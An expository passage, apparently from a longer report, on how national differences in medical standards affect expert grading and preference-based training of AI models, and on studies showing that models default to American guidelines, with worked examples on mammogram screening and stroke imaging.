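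Doctors in the same country also disagree a great deal. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, asked 25 physicians based in the United States to choose between two defensible recommendations in each of 50 dilemmas. In 24 of the dilemmas, neither choice won more than 70% of the votes, so over 42% of pairs of physicians disagreed. The researchers had picked hard cases, but ordinary practice varies as well. Navandi, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' practices and attitudes toward depression assessment*, surveyed 585 clinicians, mostly in Britain, the United States, Sweden and the Netherlands. Country explained 7.4% of the variation in how they assessed depression, and differences between individuals explained 84.8%. The clinicians were volunteers, and four countries are too few for a precise estimate. If a developer attributed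 every disagreement between an American and a German to their countries, it would include many that two Americans would also have had.

### A test that would isolate the country

A developer could isolate the effect of country by comparing pairs of raters in two rounds. In the first round, at least two experts from each of two countries grade the same answers to questions that don't mention a country. For example, two Americans and two Germans form two same-country pairs and four cross-country pairs for each answer. The developer should match the experts on specialty and experience, so that it doesn't compare American cardiologists with German family doctors.

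In the second round, each question states where the user lives, half in the United States and half in Germany, and every expert grades by that country's rules. The experts need a copy of those rules, because an American who doesn't know the German guideline would keep disagreeing for that reason alone. They should also be new to the questions, since people remember their earlier grades.

Suppose that 15% of same-country pairs and 25% of cross-country pairs disagree in the first round. (The 15% is realistic, because pairs of the ten physicians who graded models' answers in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) disagreed about 16% of the time.) The second round could then go several ways.

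| | Country not stated | Stated: gap closes | Stated: gap halves | Stated: no change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same-country pairs that disagree | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Cross-country pairs that disagree | 25% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| Jurisdictional part | | 10 points | 5 points | 0 |

If the gap closes, 10 of the 25 points are jurisdictional. The other 15 are ordinary disagreement between colleagues in the same country. Any gap that remains after the second round has another cause, such as medical training, translation or attitudes to risk. The same-country rate may fall too, for example because one American had assumed that the user was American and another hadn't. That part of the drop would also be jurisdictional.

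The 10-point gap is an average over all questions, so it could come from only a few of them. Suppose two countries have opposite standards on some questions, and 8% of doctors in each country depart from their own standard. About 15% of same-country pairs and 85% of cross-country pairs would disagree on those questions. If one question in seven were like this, the gap would be 10 points even if the country of practice made no difference on the other six. The developer should therefore also report the gap by topic. HealthBench's 1,097 conversations on global health would be a sensible place to start, since Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* describes that theme as adapting to varied healthcare contexts.

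*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) measured regional differences in a different kind of judgment, how offensive people find social media posts. It used ratings from 4,309 people in eight world regions and divided the agreement within each group of raters by the group's agreement with everyone else. The ratio was 1.31 for North America, meaning that North Americans agreed more with each other than with outsiders, and 1.00 for the region around China.

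Their method also tests whether the result could be due to chance. Ordinary significance tests don't apply because each rater contributes to many pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. Instead, a script shuffles the raters' group labels many times and recalculates the result after each shuffle. If only a small percentage of the shuffled results are as extreme as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. But Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish disagreement worth keeping from disagreement caused by, say, poor training. The second round, with the country stated, partly separates the two.

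### Models of rater error

Without such a test, a developer may treat every split as somebody's mistake and use a statistical model to find out whose. The classic choice is the Dawid–Skene model, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It estimates how often each rater is wrong even though nobody knows the right answers:

1. Take the majority's grade in each case as the provisional truth.
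2. Compare each rater's grades with the provisional truth to estimate that rater's error rates.
3. Work out the most likely truth again, giving more weight to raters with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

In a simplified version, each rater has a single accuracy $a$, and their vote has weight $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. A rater who clicks at random is right half the time and gets a weight of zero, so the weights are a good way to find careless raters.

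The model goes wrong when raters follow different standards. Suppose seven American and three British doctors grade 100 answers. The two countries' standards give the same grade to 80 answers and opposite grades to the other 20, and every doctor grades 95% of answers correctly by their own country's standard. Because the Americans are the majority, the model treats their standard as correct and estimates their accuracy at about 95%. It estimates the British doctors' accuracy at about 77%, because they match the American standard on most of the 80 shared answers but on hardly any of the 20 disputed ones.

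An American vote then has a weight of 2.94 and a British vote 1.21. If all the doctors follow their own country's standard on a disputed answer, the American votes total 20.6 and the British votes 3.6. In the model, these totals give odds of more than 20 million to one that the American grade is correct, even though three of the ten doctors rejected it. The British votes also count for less on the other 80 answers, where the British doctors are just as accurate as the Americans. A developer that dismissed every rater who scored below 80% would lose all three British doctors.

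The model assumes that each case has one true grade and that raters make their mistakes independently. Neither assumption holds here, because the British doctors "err" together on the same 20 answers. Fitting the model separately within each country would solve the problem, raising each British doctor's estimated accuracy to about 95%, but it requires knowing where each rater practices.

Experts can also disagree consistently for reasons other than nationality. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three mental health experts rated a model's answers. One expert gave 92% of the answers a 2 for keeping appropriate boundaries, while another gave a mix of 3s, 4s and 5s. The paper argues against averaging such ratings because the midpoint represents no expert's clinical judgment. Stating the user's country might not have changed any of these scores.

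### Discussion between experts

A developer can also use *structured adjudication*, in which experts who disagree look at the case again, read each other's reasons, and then revise or keep their grades. This works well for correcting errors. If a doctor misreads 134/84 as 143/84, a colleague can point to the number and the doctor will change the grade.

Experts in the same country sometimes still disagree after discussion. According to *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (2025), a study of answers to hospital patients' questions, some disagreement is likely to remain after adjudication because questions are ambiguous and clinicians' judgment differs. Borgohain and Mariathas cite earlier work that separates "resolvable" from "irresolvable" disagreement. Argument won't resolve a jurisdictional disagreement but one additional fact will, so it doesn't fit neatly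 into either group.

A Californian and a Texan therapist might disagree about an answer that tells a therapist to warn a patient's intended victim, with the Californian citing *Tarasoff* and the Texan citing *Thapar*. Each can convince the other about the law in their own state, but they can't work out which law applies because the question doesn't say where the therapist practices. If the developer insists on a joint grade, the more persuasive or more senior therapist may win, or they may settle on something vague, such as "consider warning her", which understates the duty in California and ignores the legal problem with warning her in Texas.

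The discussion is still useful if somebody records the reasons. Once the Texan says "not in Texas", the developer knows which fact is missing. The form therefore needs a third option, "depends on the jurisdiction", besides "met" and "not met".

### Evidence and local judgment in guidelines

Guideline committees have also long had to decide which parts of a foreign colleague's conclusion they can use. Many rely on GRADE, a method for rating medical evidence and making recommendations. An international working group began developing it in 2000, and its users include the World Health Organization and NICE, according to *Ideometrics*. GRADE rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, and separately rates the strength of a recommendation, which also depends on values, costs and other considerations.

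GRADE's *evidence-to-decision framework* lists those considerations as questions that a panel answers before it votes. *Using the GRADE‐ADOLOPMENT framework in developing the Philippine national screening guideline recommendations* (Cabaluna, Villarruz‐Sulit and colleagues, 2024) describes a panel that answered eleven. The questions differ in how well an answer from one country applies in another.

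| Question | Can a panel reuse another country's answer? |
| --- | --- |
| How large are the benefits and harms? | Largely, after adjusting for local disease rates |
| How accurate is the test? | Largely, if laboratories and patients are similar |
| Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | Only if people value the outcomes similarly |
| Is the condition a priority? | No |
| What does screening cost, and is it worth the money? | No |
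| Is it fair, acceptable and feasible? | No |

The adjustment for disease rates matters because trials usually measure relative effects. If a drug prevents a fifth of strokes, it prevents 2 per 1,000 people in a country where 10 would otherwise have had one, and 8 per 1,000 in a country where 40 would have. Doctors in both countries can rely on the same trial, but the drug prevents four times as many strokes per 1,000 people in the second.

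*ADOLOPMENT* is GRADE's procedure for using foreign guidelines. A panel chooses a trustworthy guideline, updates its evidence, adds local information and answers the framework's questions. It then adopts the recommendation unchanged, adapts it or develops a new one.

The Philippine panel took six months to produce 23 recommendations, drawing mainly on American, Canadian and World Health Organization guidelines. It adopted 13, adapted 4 and wrote 6 from scratch. For example, the American guideline offers regular colonoscopies as a way to screen for bowel cancer, but this is too expensive in the Philippines, so the panel recommended a yearly stool test instead, with a colonoscopy only when there is a reason for one. Countries can also apply the same recommendation differently. The panel adopted screening for obesity by body mass index but used the Asia-Pacific cut-offs, which are lower than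 the usual ones, so a Filipino and a Canadian doctor could both approve of the screening but disagree about who is overweight.

Darzi, Harfouche and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptation of the 2015 American College of Rheumatology treatment guideline*, applied the procedure to eight American recommendations on early rheumatoid arthritis. The American group shared its evidence files, and the team added five new trials. The panel, which included specialists from across the Eastern Mediterranean, then changed five of the eight recommendations from strong to conditional, meaning the right choice depends more on circumstances. It gave cost as a reason in all five cases and fairness in four, but the balance of benefits and harms in only one.

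A developer can't convene a panel for every criterion in HealthBench, but it can ask disagreeing experts which of the framework's questions they answer differently. If they differ on how many deaths a test prevents, one of them may be wrong, and they should review the trials together. If they differ on whether the test is affordable or available, the developer should keep both grades and record the country for each.

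## What does a model learn when feedback from several countries is averaged?

If a developer doesn't record which country each grade came from, training merges the grades into one score per answer. For the mammogram question, that score depends on how many doctors the developer recruited in each country. Users everywhere then get either the answer that the larger group of doctors prefers or a vague answer that is nobody's first choice.

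### One question, two answers

Suppose many doctors compare two answers to the 42-year-old's question. One tells her to book a mammogram because screening starts at 40, and the other tells her to wait until about 50. Americans make up 70% of the doctors and prefer "start at 40" in 95% of their comparisons. The other 30% are British and prefer it in 10% of theirs. Across the whole pool, "start at 40" wins with probability

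$$p = 0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.10 = 0.695$$

Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the two scores, $r_{40} - r_{50}$. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that "start at 40" wins with probability $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. The average penalty per comparison is therefore

$$L(\Delta) = -p \ln \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\ln\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr)$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(\Delta) - p$, so the penalty is smallest when the predicted probability $\sigma(\Delta)$ equals the observed probability $p$. Solving for the gap gives $\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

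| Doctors | Prefer "start at 40" | Score gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American | 95% | +2.94 |
| British | 10% | −2.20 |
| Pooled | 69.5% | +0.82 |

A gap of 0.82 describes a doctor who mildly prefers to start at 40, but no doctor in the pool has that preference. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call such a rater a "mythical" user in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. More comparisons from the same mix of doctors wouldn't help, because the gap would still be 0.82.

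The chatbot ends up favoring the American answer much more strongly than its reward model does. Developers usually train it to maximize the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting from its original behavior. If $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty, the best policy multiplies the original odds of the two answers by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of "start at 40" rise about 3,800-fold. A chatbot that originally gave the two answers equally often would, after training, give the American one to almost everyone, including the woman in Leeds.

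The favored answer changes when the American share $s$ falls below about 47%, the solution of $0.95s + 0.10(1-s) = 0.5$. If Americans made up 40% of the doctors, the same training would make the chatbot give the British answer about 92% of the time, even to users in Ohio. The advice would change only because the developer had recruited a different mix of doctors, since the evidence and both national standards would be the same.

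### Hidden context and the Borda count

Real chatbots can give many different answers to a question. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how ordinary preference learning ranks them when hidden context affects the raters' choices. They proved that it follows the *Borda count*, an old voting rule. One way to calculate an answer's Borda score is to add up its chances of beating each of the other answers:

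$$B(a) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(\text{a random rater prefers } a \text{ to } b)$$

The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score, and equally frequent comparisons of every pair. The reason is fairly simple. At the lowest penalty, the slope is zero for every answer, which means that (leaving out a small technical term)

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = B(a)$$

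The left side is the number of wins that the reward model predicts for answer $a$, and the right side is the number it actually gets. An answer with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so ranking answers by score is the same as ranking them by wins.

Now suppose three countries have the same number of doctors but different standards. Answers A, B and C are each right in a different country. Answer V, "Ask your doctor when you should start," is vague. Every doctor ranks the answer that is right in their own country first, V second, and the other two tied for last.

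| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against V | Borda score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1.33 |
| B | 1/2 | | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1.33 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/2 | | 1/3 | 1.33 |
| V | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | | 2.00 |

The vague answer scores $\ln 2$, or 0.69 points, higher than each of the others, although no doctor ranks it first. With $\beta = 0.1$ and four answers that were equally likely before training, the trained chatbot would give the vague answer more than 99% of the time.

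Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, call this "mediocrity promotion". In their example, one group of users strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries win the Borda count, although long and short summaries are both more valuable on average.

Whether the vague answer is a bad result depends on how much better or worse each answer is for the user, which comparisons don't record. Suppose the right answer for a user's country is worth 4 points to her, the vague one 1 and a wrong one 0. With equally many users in each country, A, B and C are each worth 1.33 on average, which is more than V. If a wrong answer does harm and is worth −4, their averages fall to −1.33 and V is the best choice. The doctors would rank the answers identically in both cases,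 so the reward model would learn the same scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that, with hidden context, no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value.

The same weakness can hurt a minority with a lot at stake. Their example is a chatbot that advises American high school students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. Ordinary training removes this information, which greatly harms the poorer students just to spare the majority a little reading.

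An answer that explained all three countries' standards could win for the same reason as V, if every doctor ranked it second. But it can only win if the chatbot produces it and the developer includes it in the comparisons.

Adding an answer to the comparison, or removing one, can change which of the others wins. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colors. Two prefer red to green and green to blue, and three prefer blue to red and red to green. Red comes first with 7 pairwise wins, against 6 for blue and 2 for green, although a majority likes blue best. If green, which nobody ranks first, is removed, blue beats red by three to two.

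Shirali and colleagues looked for this problem in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center opinion surveys, treating the possible responses as the candidates. In 306 of the questions, they could change the Borda ranking just by changing how often each response appeared in the comparisons, and in 136 the top response changed. A developer who recruited the same doctors could therefore end up favoring a different country's standard if the chatbot drafted a different mix of answers.

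### Averages that no country uses

Some feedback is numerical. If an American expert writes that high blood pressure starts at a systolic reading of 130 and a British expert writes 140, the average is 135, a threshold that none of the guidelines compared earlier uses. A model using 135 would wrongly classify an American at 132 as not having hypertension and a Briton at 137 as having it. Weighting the average to reflect a pool that is 70% American gives 133, so the man at 134/84 would have hypertension under the weighted average but not under the simple one.

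A chatbot trained to imitate the experts' written answers would tend to give some users 130 and others 140, and probably wouldn't give anyone 135. The false average appears when a developer averages the numbers before training, or trains a model to predict a number by minimizing the squared error. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that such a model converges on the mean over the hidden context.

Ratings have the same problem. *PEBS* (2026) proposes a correction for raters who use a 0–100 scale differently, but it can't resolve the disagreement between the two mammogram doctors, who may give equally high ratings overall.

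### When pooling works

Pooling is the right method for many questions. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a majority vote's chance of being correct rises toward 100% as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the conditions for this result: the question must have a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote, each voter must be right more than half the time, and their errors must be independent.

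Whether a particular X-ray shows a tumor does not depend on the country where it is read. If each radiologist is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92%.

In practice, errors are rarely independent. Voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake because they relied on the same evidence or learned the same methods. Recruiting radiologists from several countries may help, since people who trained in different places are less likely to make the same mistakes.

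The correct starting age for screening depends on the country. Suppose the developer draws doctors at random from the 70/30 pool, takes a majority vote, and gives the result to every user.

| Doctors voting | Vote is right for an American user | Vote is right for a British user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| 3 | 78% | 22% |
| 11 | 92% | 8% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

Each additional pair of doctors makes the advice worse for British users, but an overall accuracy figure would hide this. If 70% of the users are American too, a single doctor's verdict is right for 58% of users on average, and a very large panel's vote is right for 70%. Overall accuracy would rise by 12 points while accuracy for British users fell to almost zero.

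Pooling feedback *within* a country still reduces errors. If each British doctor applies the British standard correctly 90% of the time, the majority vote of eleven British doctors is correct by that standard more than 99.9% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found a similar condition for preference learning, which ranks answers by their average value if the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, independently of the others. Noise from a tired or hurried rater may roughly meet this condition, but the effect of a national standard doesn't, because the standard that makes an American doctor score "start at 40" higher also makes her score "start at 50" lower.

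### Other ways to choose one answer

A developer might hope that a better voting rule would solve the problem. But suppose the question doesn't reveal the user's country, and the chatbot recommends starting at 40 with probability $q$. It is then right for American users with probability $q$ and for British users with probability at most $1-q$. The two probabilities can't add up to more than 1, whatever method the developer used to set $q$. (A single answer can avoid this limit only by giving both standards.)

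| Method | Likely result for the mammogram question in the 70/30 pool |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary preference learning | "Start at 40" for nearly everyone |
| Majority vote | "Start at 40" for everyone |
| Proportional answers | "Start at 40" for about 70% of users, whatever their country |
| Protecting the worst-off group | A coin toss, or a vague answer |
| Avoiding answers with a wide spread of scores | A vague answer |

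A majority vote ignores the Borda scores and picks the answer that beats every other answer head to head, if there is one. In the 70/30 pool, that answer is "start at 40". With three countries, it is the vague answer, which beats each of the others by two to one. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), ordinary reward learning also follows the majority if only one rater labels each comparison. The woman in Leeds would still get the majority's advice.

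Sometimes A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no answer beats all the others. *Nash learning from human feedback*, an alternative to ordinary training, can handle such cycles by looking for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average. This matches a voting rule called *maximal lotteries*. In a perfectly balanced cycle, the model gives each of the three answers a third of the time, so a user would get a randomly chosen country's standard.

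Gölz and colleagues compared the two training methods by their *distortion*, the highest average value any policy could achieve divided by the average value the method achieves. Nash learning has the lowest possible worst-case distortion, while ordinary training can do far worse, especially when the trained model has to stay close to the original. Some loss is unavoidable. If raters would choose a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time, and each gives one comparison, every method has some population in which it achieves less than 40% of the best average value.

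The best average comes from a policy that treats all users alike, so a method with no distortion could still give every British user the American answer if that maximized the average.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes aligning a model with each group of raters in proportion to the group's share of the population. Random dictatorship, which follows one randomly chosen rater, has a similar effect. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as the main example of a rule that gives raters no reason to misreport their preferences. Both methods are sensible ways to represent a range of opinion, but for the starting age they would give the British standard to 30% of the Americans and the American standard to 70% of the Britons.

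**Protecting the worst-off group.** Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a model to maximize the score of whichever group is least satisfied. Their method has three steps:

1. Assign each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on the raters assigned to it, and repeat both steps until the groups stop changing.
3. Train the chatbot, always working to raise the score of the group that currently has the lowest.

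The MaxMin-RLHF paper used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different tastes. When the groups were equally large, a pooled reward model predicted one group's preferences with 67% accuracy and the other's with 70%. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy rose to 72% for that group and fell to 42% for the smaller one, worse than guessing. A chatbot trained on the unequal pool beat the original model in 55% of comparisons when judged by the larger group's preferences, but in only 45% when judged by the smaller group's. A chatbot trained with MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% and 60% of comparisons, respectively.

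These are good results, but in these experiments one answer could satisfy both groups. In another of the experiments, most raters wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted short ones, and the chatbot learned to write short positive reviews. No single answer can satisfy both groups when experts in one country would tell a woman to book a mammogram now and experts in another would tell her to wait eight years.

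Suppose there are two countries and, as before, each group values its own country's answer at 4, the vague answer at 1 and a wrong answer at 0. Tossing a coin between the two national answers gives each group an average of 2, while the vague answer gives each group 1, so MaxMin-RLHF would choose the coin toss. If a wrong answer is worth −4 instead, the coin toss averages 0 and MaxMin-RLHF would choose the vague answer.

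Comparisons determine only the gaps between scores, so they can't establish which group is worst off. If every score in the British reward model were ten points higher, the Americans would appear worse off and the chatbot would favor them. Shirali and colleagues prove that only weighted averages of the groups' scores avoid this problem.

The grouping step may be more useful than the final policy. In the simulation, it sorted every rater into the correct group after four rounds without group labels. It needs an identifier that links each rater's judgments, and it divides raters in whatever way best predicts their choices. With real doctors, that division might be by country, but it could just as well be by how much they dislike long answers.

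**Learning the spread.** Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores. One version outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and predicts that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide range suggests that something outside the text affects the raters' choices.

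The method was tested on a dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful answers were and others how harmless, and the model was not told which was which. When the model learned from the helpfulness data alone, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores. The figure was 77% for the harmlessness data alone. It fell to 53% for the combined data, so the method had detected that the raters were using different criteria.

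The researchers then ranked answers by the bottom 1% of each answer's range of scores instead of the middle. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, an ordinary reward model ranked the harmful answer higher in 25% of cases. One version of the cautious ranking did so in 13%, and it was only slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness.

For the mammogram question, a cautious method would favor a vague answer. Suppose "start at 40" is worth 2 to an American and −2 to a Briton, and the vague answer is worth 0 to both. In the 70/30 pool, "start at 40" has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.83. A normal distribution with those values has a 1st percentile of about −3.5, well below the vague answer's 0. Choosing the vague answer protects British women from the wrong advice but also deprives American women of the right advice. The method is more useful for flagging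 questions, since a developer could send those with the widest ranges of scores to experts and ask what the scores depend on.

### What anonymous comparisons can't reveal

Theorists are still looking for better ways to combine feedback. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every training objective based on preferences is implicitly a voting rule. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) studies how to make such rules satisfy formal standards of fairness. *The Sign Estimator* (ICML 2026) finds that the usual method gives weak or uncertain preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

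Recovering the true average of the two national score gaps could make the advice to British users worse. Weighted 70/30, that average is $0.7 \times 2.94 - 0.3 \times 2.20 = 1.40$. Ordinary training gives 0.82, so the corrected method would favor the American answer more strongly.

Shirali and colleagues prove that nobody can reliably recover that average from anonymous comparisons. If raters of every type label every comparison, a developer can train the chatbot directly on the comparisons and get the right average. But with more than three types, any such method has to discard every comparison the types disagree on. In tests with simulated raters, a method of this kind raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. For questions about national standards, the discarded comparisons would be the ones that show where countries differ.

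The developer also needs to know why the raters disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a question on which anonymous raters split evenly between two answers. If every rater chose almost at random, the developer should average out the noise. If half firmly prefer one answer and half the other, it should give different users different answers. If nobody has a preference and the raters picked only because the form required it, the developer should ask for more information. Saravanan and colleagues prove that no analysis of the anonymous choices can distinguish these three cases.

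Two changes to data collection would help. Letting raters abstain shows how many of them have no preference. Asking the same rater twice shows how firm the preferences are. In the 70/30 pool, two randomly chosen doctors disagree about the mammogram answers 42% of the time, but a doctor asked twice would disagree with themselves only 12% of the time. If all the doctors were equally undecided, both figures would be 42%. (The calculation assumes that doctors don't simply remember and repeat their earlier choice.)

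Another change, suggested in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026), is to have raters rank three answers instead of choosing between two. The paper shows that rankings of three can be enough to identify hidden types of rater, but choices between two aren't. A ranking shows which preferences occur together in the same person, information that is lost when choices are separate and anonymous.

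None of these techniques shows why the groups differ. A 30-point gap between the two disagreement rates would look the same if the doctors were instead divided over whether to mention false alarms. To find out whether the division is national, the developer has to record where each doctor practices or ask the question again with a country named. It can then train a reward model that takes the country as an input and scores the two mammogram answers differently for Ohio and Leeds.

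## Which country's rules do models assume, and which should they apply?

A model trained to give different answers in Ohio and Leeds still needs the user's location, which many users don't give. A model's *default jurisdiction* is the one whose rules it applies when the user names none. Three studies published in 2026 tried to find out which country that is. Models asked in English mostly assumed the United States, but two of the studies found that the answers changed with the language of the question.

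### Brain scans

In neuroradiology, the imaging of the brain and nervous system, national guidelines often conflict. For a suspected stroke, American protocols start with a quick CT scan to rule out bleeding, while French ones favor an early MRI. Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, collected 30 situations in which an American medical society disagreed with a French, British, Canadian or European one. The societies disagreed about whether to scan, which kind of scan to use, how soon to do it, or technical details.

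The team invented a patient for each situation and asked three models which scan to order. The models were OpenAI's o3 from the United States, Mistral Large from France and DeepSeek R1 from China. When the question named no guideline, each model chose the American option in 27 of the 30 cases. Asking in French lowered the number only slightly, to 26 for o3, 25 for DeepSeek and 24 for Mistral.

The researchers then told the models which guideline to follow. They also tried two remedies, letting the models search the web and attaching the full text of the guideline. The ranges below cover the three models.

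| Correct answers when the question named | An American guideline | Another guideline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The guideline only | 77–87% | 30–37% |
| The guideline, with web search | 80–90% | 50–80% |
| The guideline, with its text attached | 93–100% | 80–90% |

The models therefore had two problems. They assumed the American standard when nobody named one, and they often failed to apply a different standard when somebody did. The large improvement with the text attached suggests that they didn't know the other guidelines well. (Some of it may have another cause, because the team tested the two remedies on the companies' public websites but ran the other tests through their programming interfaces.)

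The 90% applies only to cases in which guidelines conflict, which the team selected deliberately, and not to radiology questions in general. With only 30 cases, the true rate for such conflicts could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 97%. The three models are also old, since Mistral Large came out in November 2024 and o3, the newest, in April 2025. The team later added MedGemma 1.5, a small medical model that Google released in January 2026. It chose the American option in 19 cases and the rival option in none, and its other answers matched neither guideline. Larger models still do better on American medicine. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) found that seven of Google's Gemini models scored 11 points higher on American scenarios than on paired international ones.

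### Taxes, pensions and public services

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) wrote 60 short legal and administrative prompts that didn't name a country, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", each in English and Chinese. Four American and three Chinese models answered each prompt with no added instruction, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give only one answer, producing 2,520 answers in total. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each answer used, without seeing which model had written it.

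| Rules used in the answer | English, no instruction | English, one answer only | Chinese, no instruction | Chinese, one answer only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 24% | 75% | 1% | 2% |
| China | 4% | 1% | 51% | 53% |
| Another country | 1% | 16% | 0% | 1% |
| Several countries, or none in particular | 72% | 9% | 48% | 43% |

(Some columns don't add up to 100% because of rounding.)

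Without an added instruction, most English answers compared several countries or described general principles. When the models had to give one answer, 74.5% of the English answers assumed the United States. The Chinese models did this even more often than the American ones (81% against 70%). In Chinese, 53.3% of the answers assumed China, hardly more than without the instruction. Asking the models to be helpful and concise made little difference in English, with 25% of the answers assuming the United States. A developer that insists on a single definite answer therefore probably makes models assume the United States more often in English, while one that wants short answers doesn't necessarily do so.

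The comparison between languages isn't perfectly even, because the Chinese prompts contain details that a model could reasonably take as clues about the country. They use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and one prompt contains 行政复议, the name of an appeal procedure in mainland Chinese law. A second annotator checked 150 answers and agreed with the first on 125, so the labels are fairly reliable but not exact.

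People also rarely type bare topics into a chatbot. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) gave three models real English questions that people had asked chatbots. An automated judge found that 9% of the answers defaulted to an American perspective without web search and 13% with it, although search reduced the rate in one model. These rates are much lower than 74.5%, partly because the country is irrelevant to many of the questions, such as which foods are high in protein.

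### A headache in six languages

Assuming the wrong country could also affect whether someone goes to hospital. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, described a 38-year-old with a two-week headache, blurred vision and morning nausea to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The model could recommend an emergency room, a doctor's appointment or self-care. Wong asked 30 times in each of six languages, then repeated the test with an added sentence saying the patient was in the United States.

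| Language | Emergency room, no location | Emergency room, patient in the US |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

The model rated the symptoms about equally serious in every language, at 7.7 to 8.0 out of 10. Translating the Japanese description into English before asking raised the emergency rate from 0% to 37%, so the content of the Japanese version probably didn't cause the 0% rate. Placing the English-speaking patient in Tokyo lowered the rate from 30% to 7%, and placing them in Mumbai lowered it to 0%.

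Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and then applies that country's habits. In Japan, for example, patients usually go to a clinic first. The Tokyo and Mumbai results show that the country matters, but Wong's explanation is incomplete. If language affected the answer only by suggesting a location, the rates should have become similar once every patient was in the United States. Instead, they ranged from 40% to 97%, a wider gap than before. Perhaps the model treats a Chinese speaker in America as someone without a regular doctor, but the experiment didn't test this. It is also hard to explain the equal rates for Arabic and English by inferred location alone.

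The study covers one model and one set of symptoms. Repeating the same question 30 times shows how consistently the model answers it, but not how it would treat 30 different patients. Wong also didn't ask doctors in each country what they would recommend, so the results can't show which rate is right.

### Why French made so little difference

Asking in French barely changed the choice of brain scan, while language made a large difference in the other two studies. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measured different things. Wang and Suresh counted an answer as Chinese if it relied on Chinese laws or institutions, even if it got them wrong. Bazerbachi and colleagues counted only answers that matched a particular guideline. A model could have recognized that a question in French probably came from France, tried to follow French practice, and still chosen the wrong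 scan.

The results with named guidelines support this explanation. In the first test, at most three of each model's answers could have matched the rival guideline. Naming that guideline raised the number to only 9 to 11 out of 30. The use of French is a vaguer hint than the guideline's name, so it could hardly have produced more correct answers. French also pointed to only some of the rival guidelines, since others came from Britain, Canada or European societies.

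Asking in French does help with some other kinds of knowledge. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) found that models did better on culture-specific questions in Chinese and French than on the same questions translated into English, but for most other languages they did as well or better in English. Imaging protocols are more obscure than most cultural facts, so the models may have had little French knowledge for a French prompt to bring out. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025), naming a culture in an English question worked better than asking in the local language without naming it.

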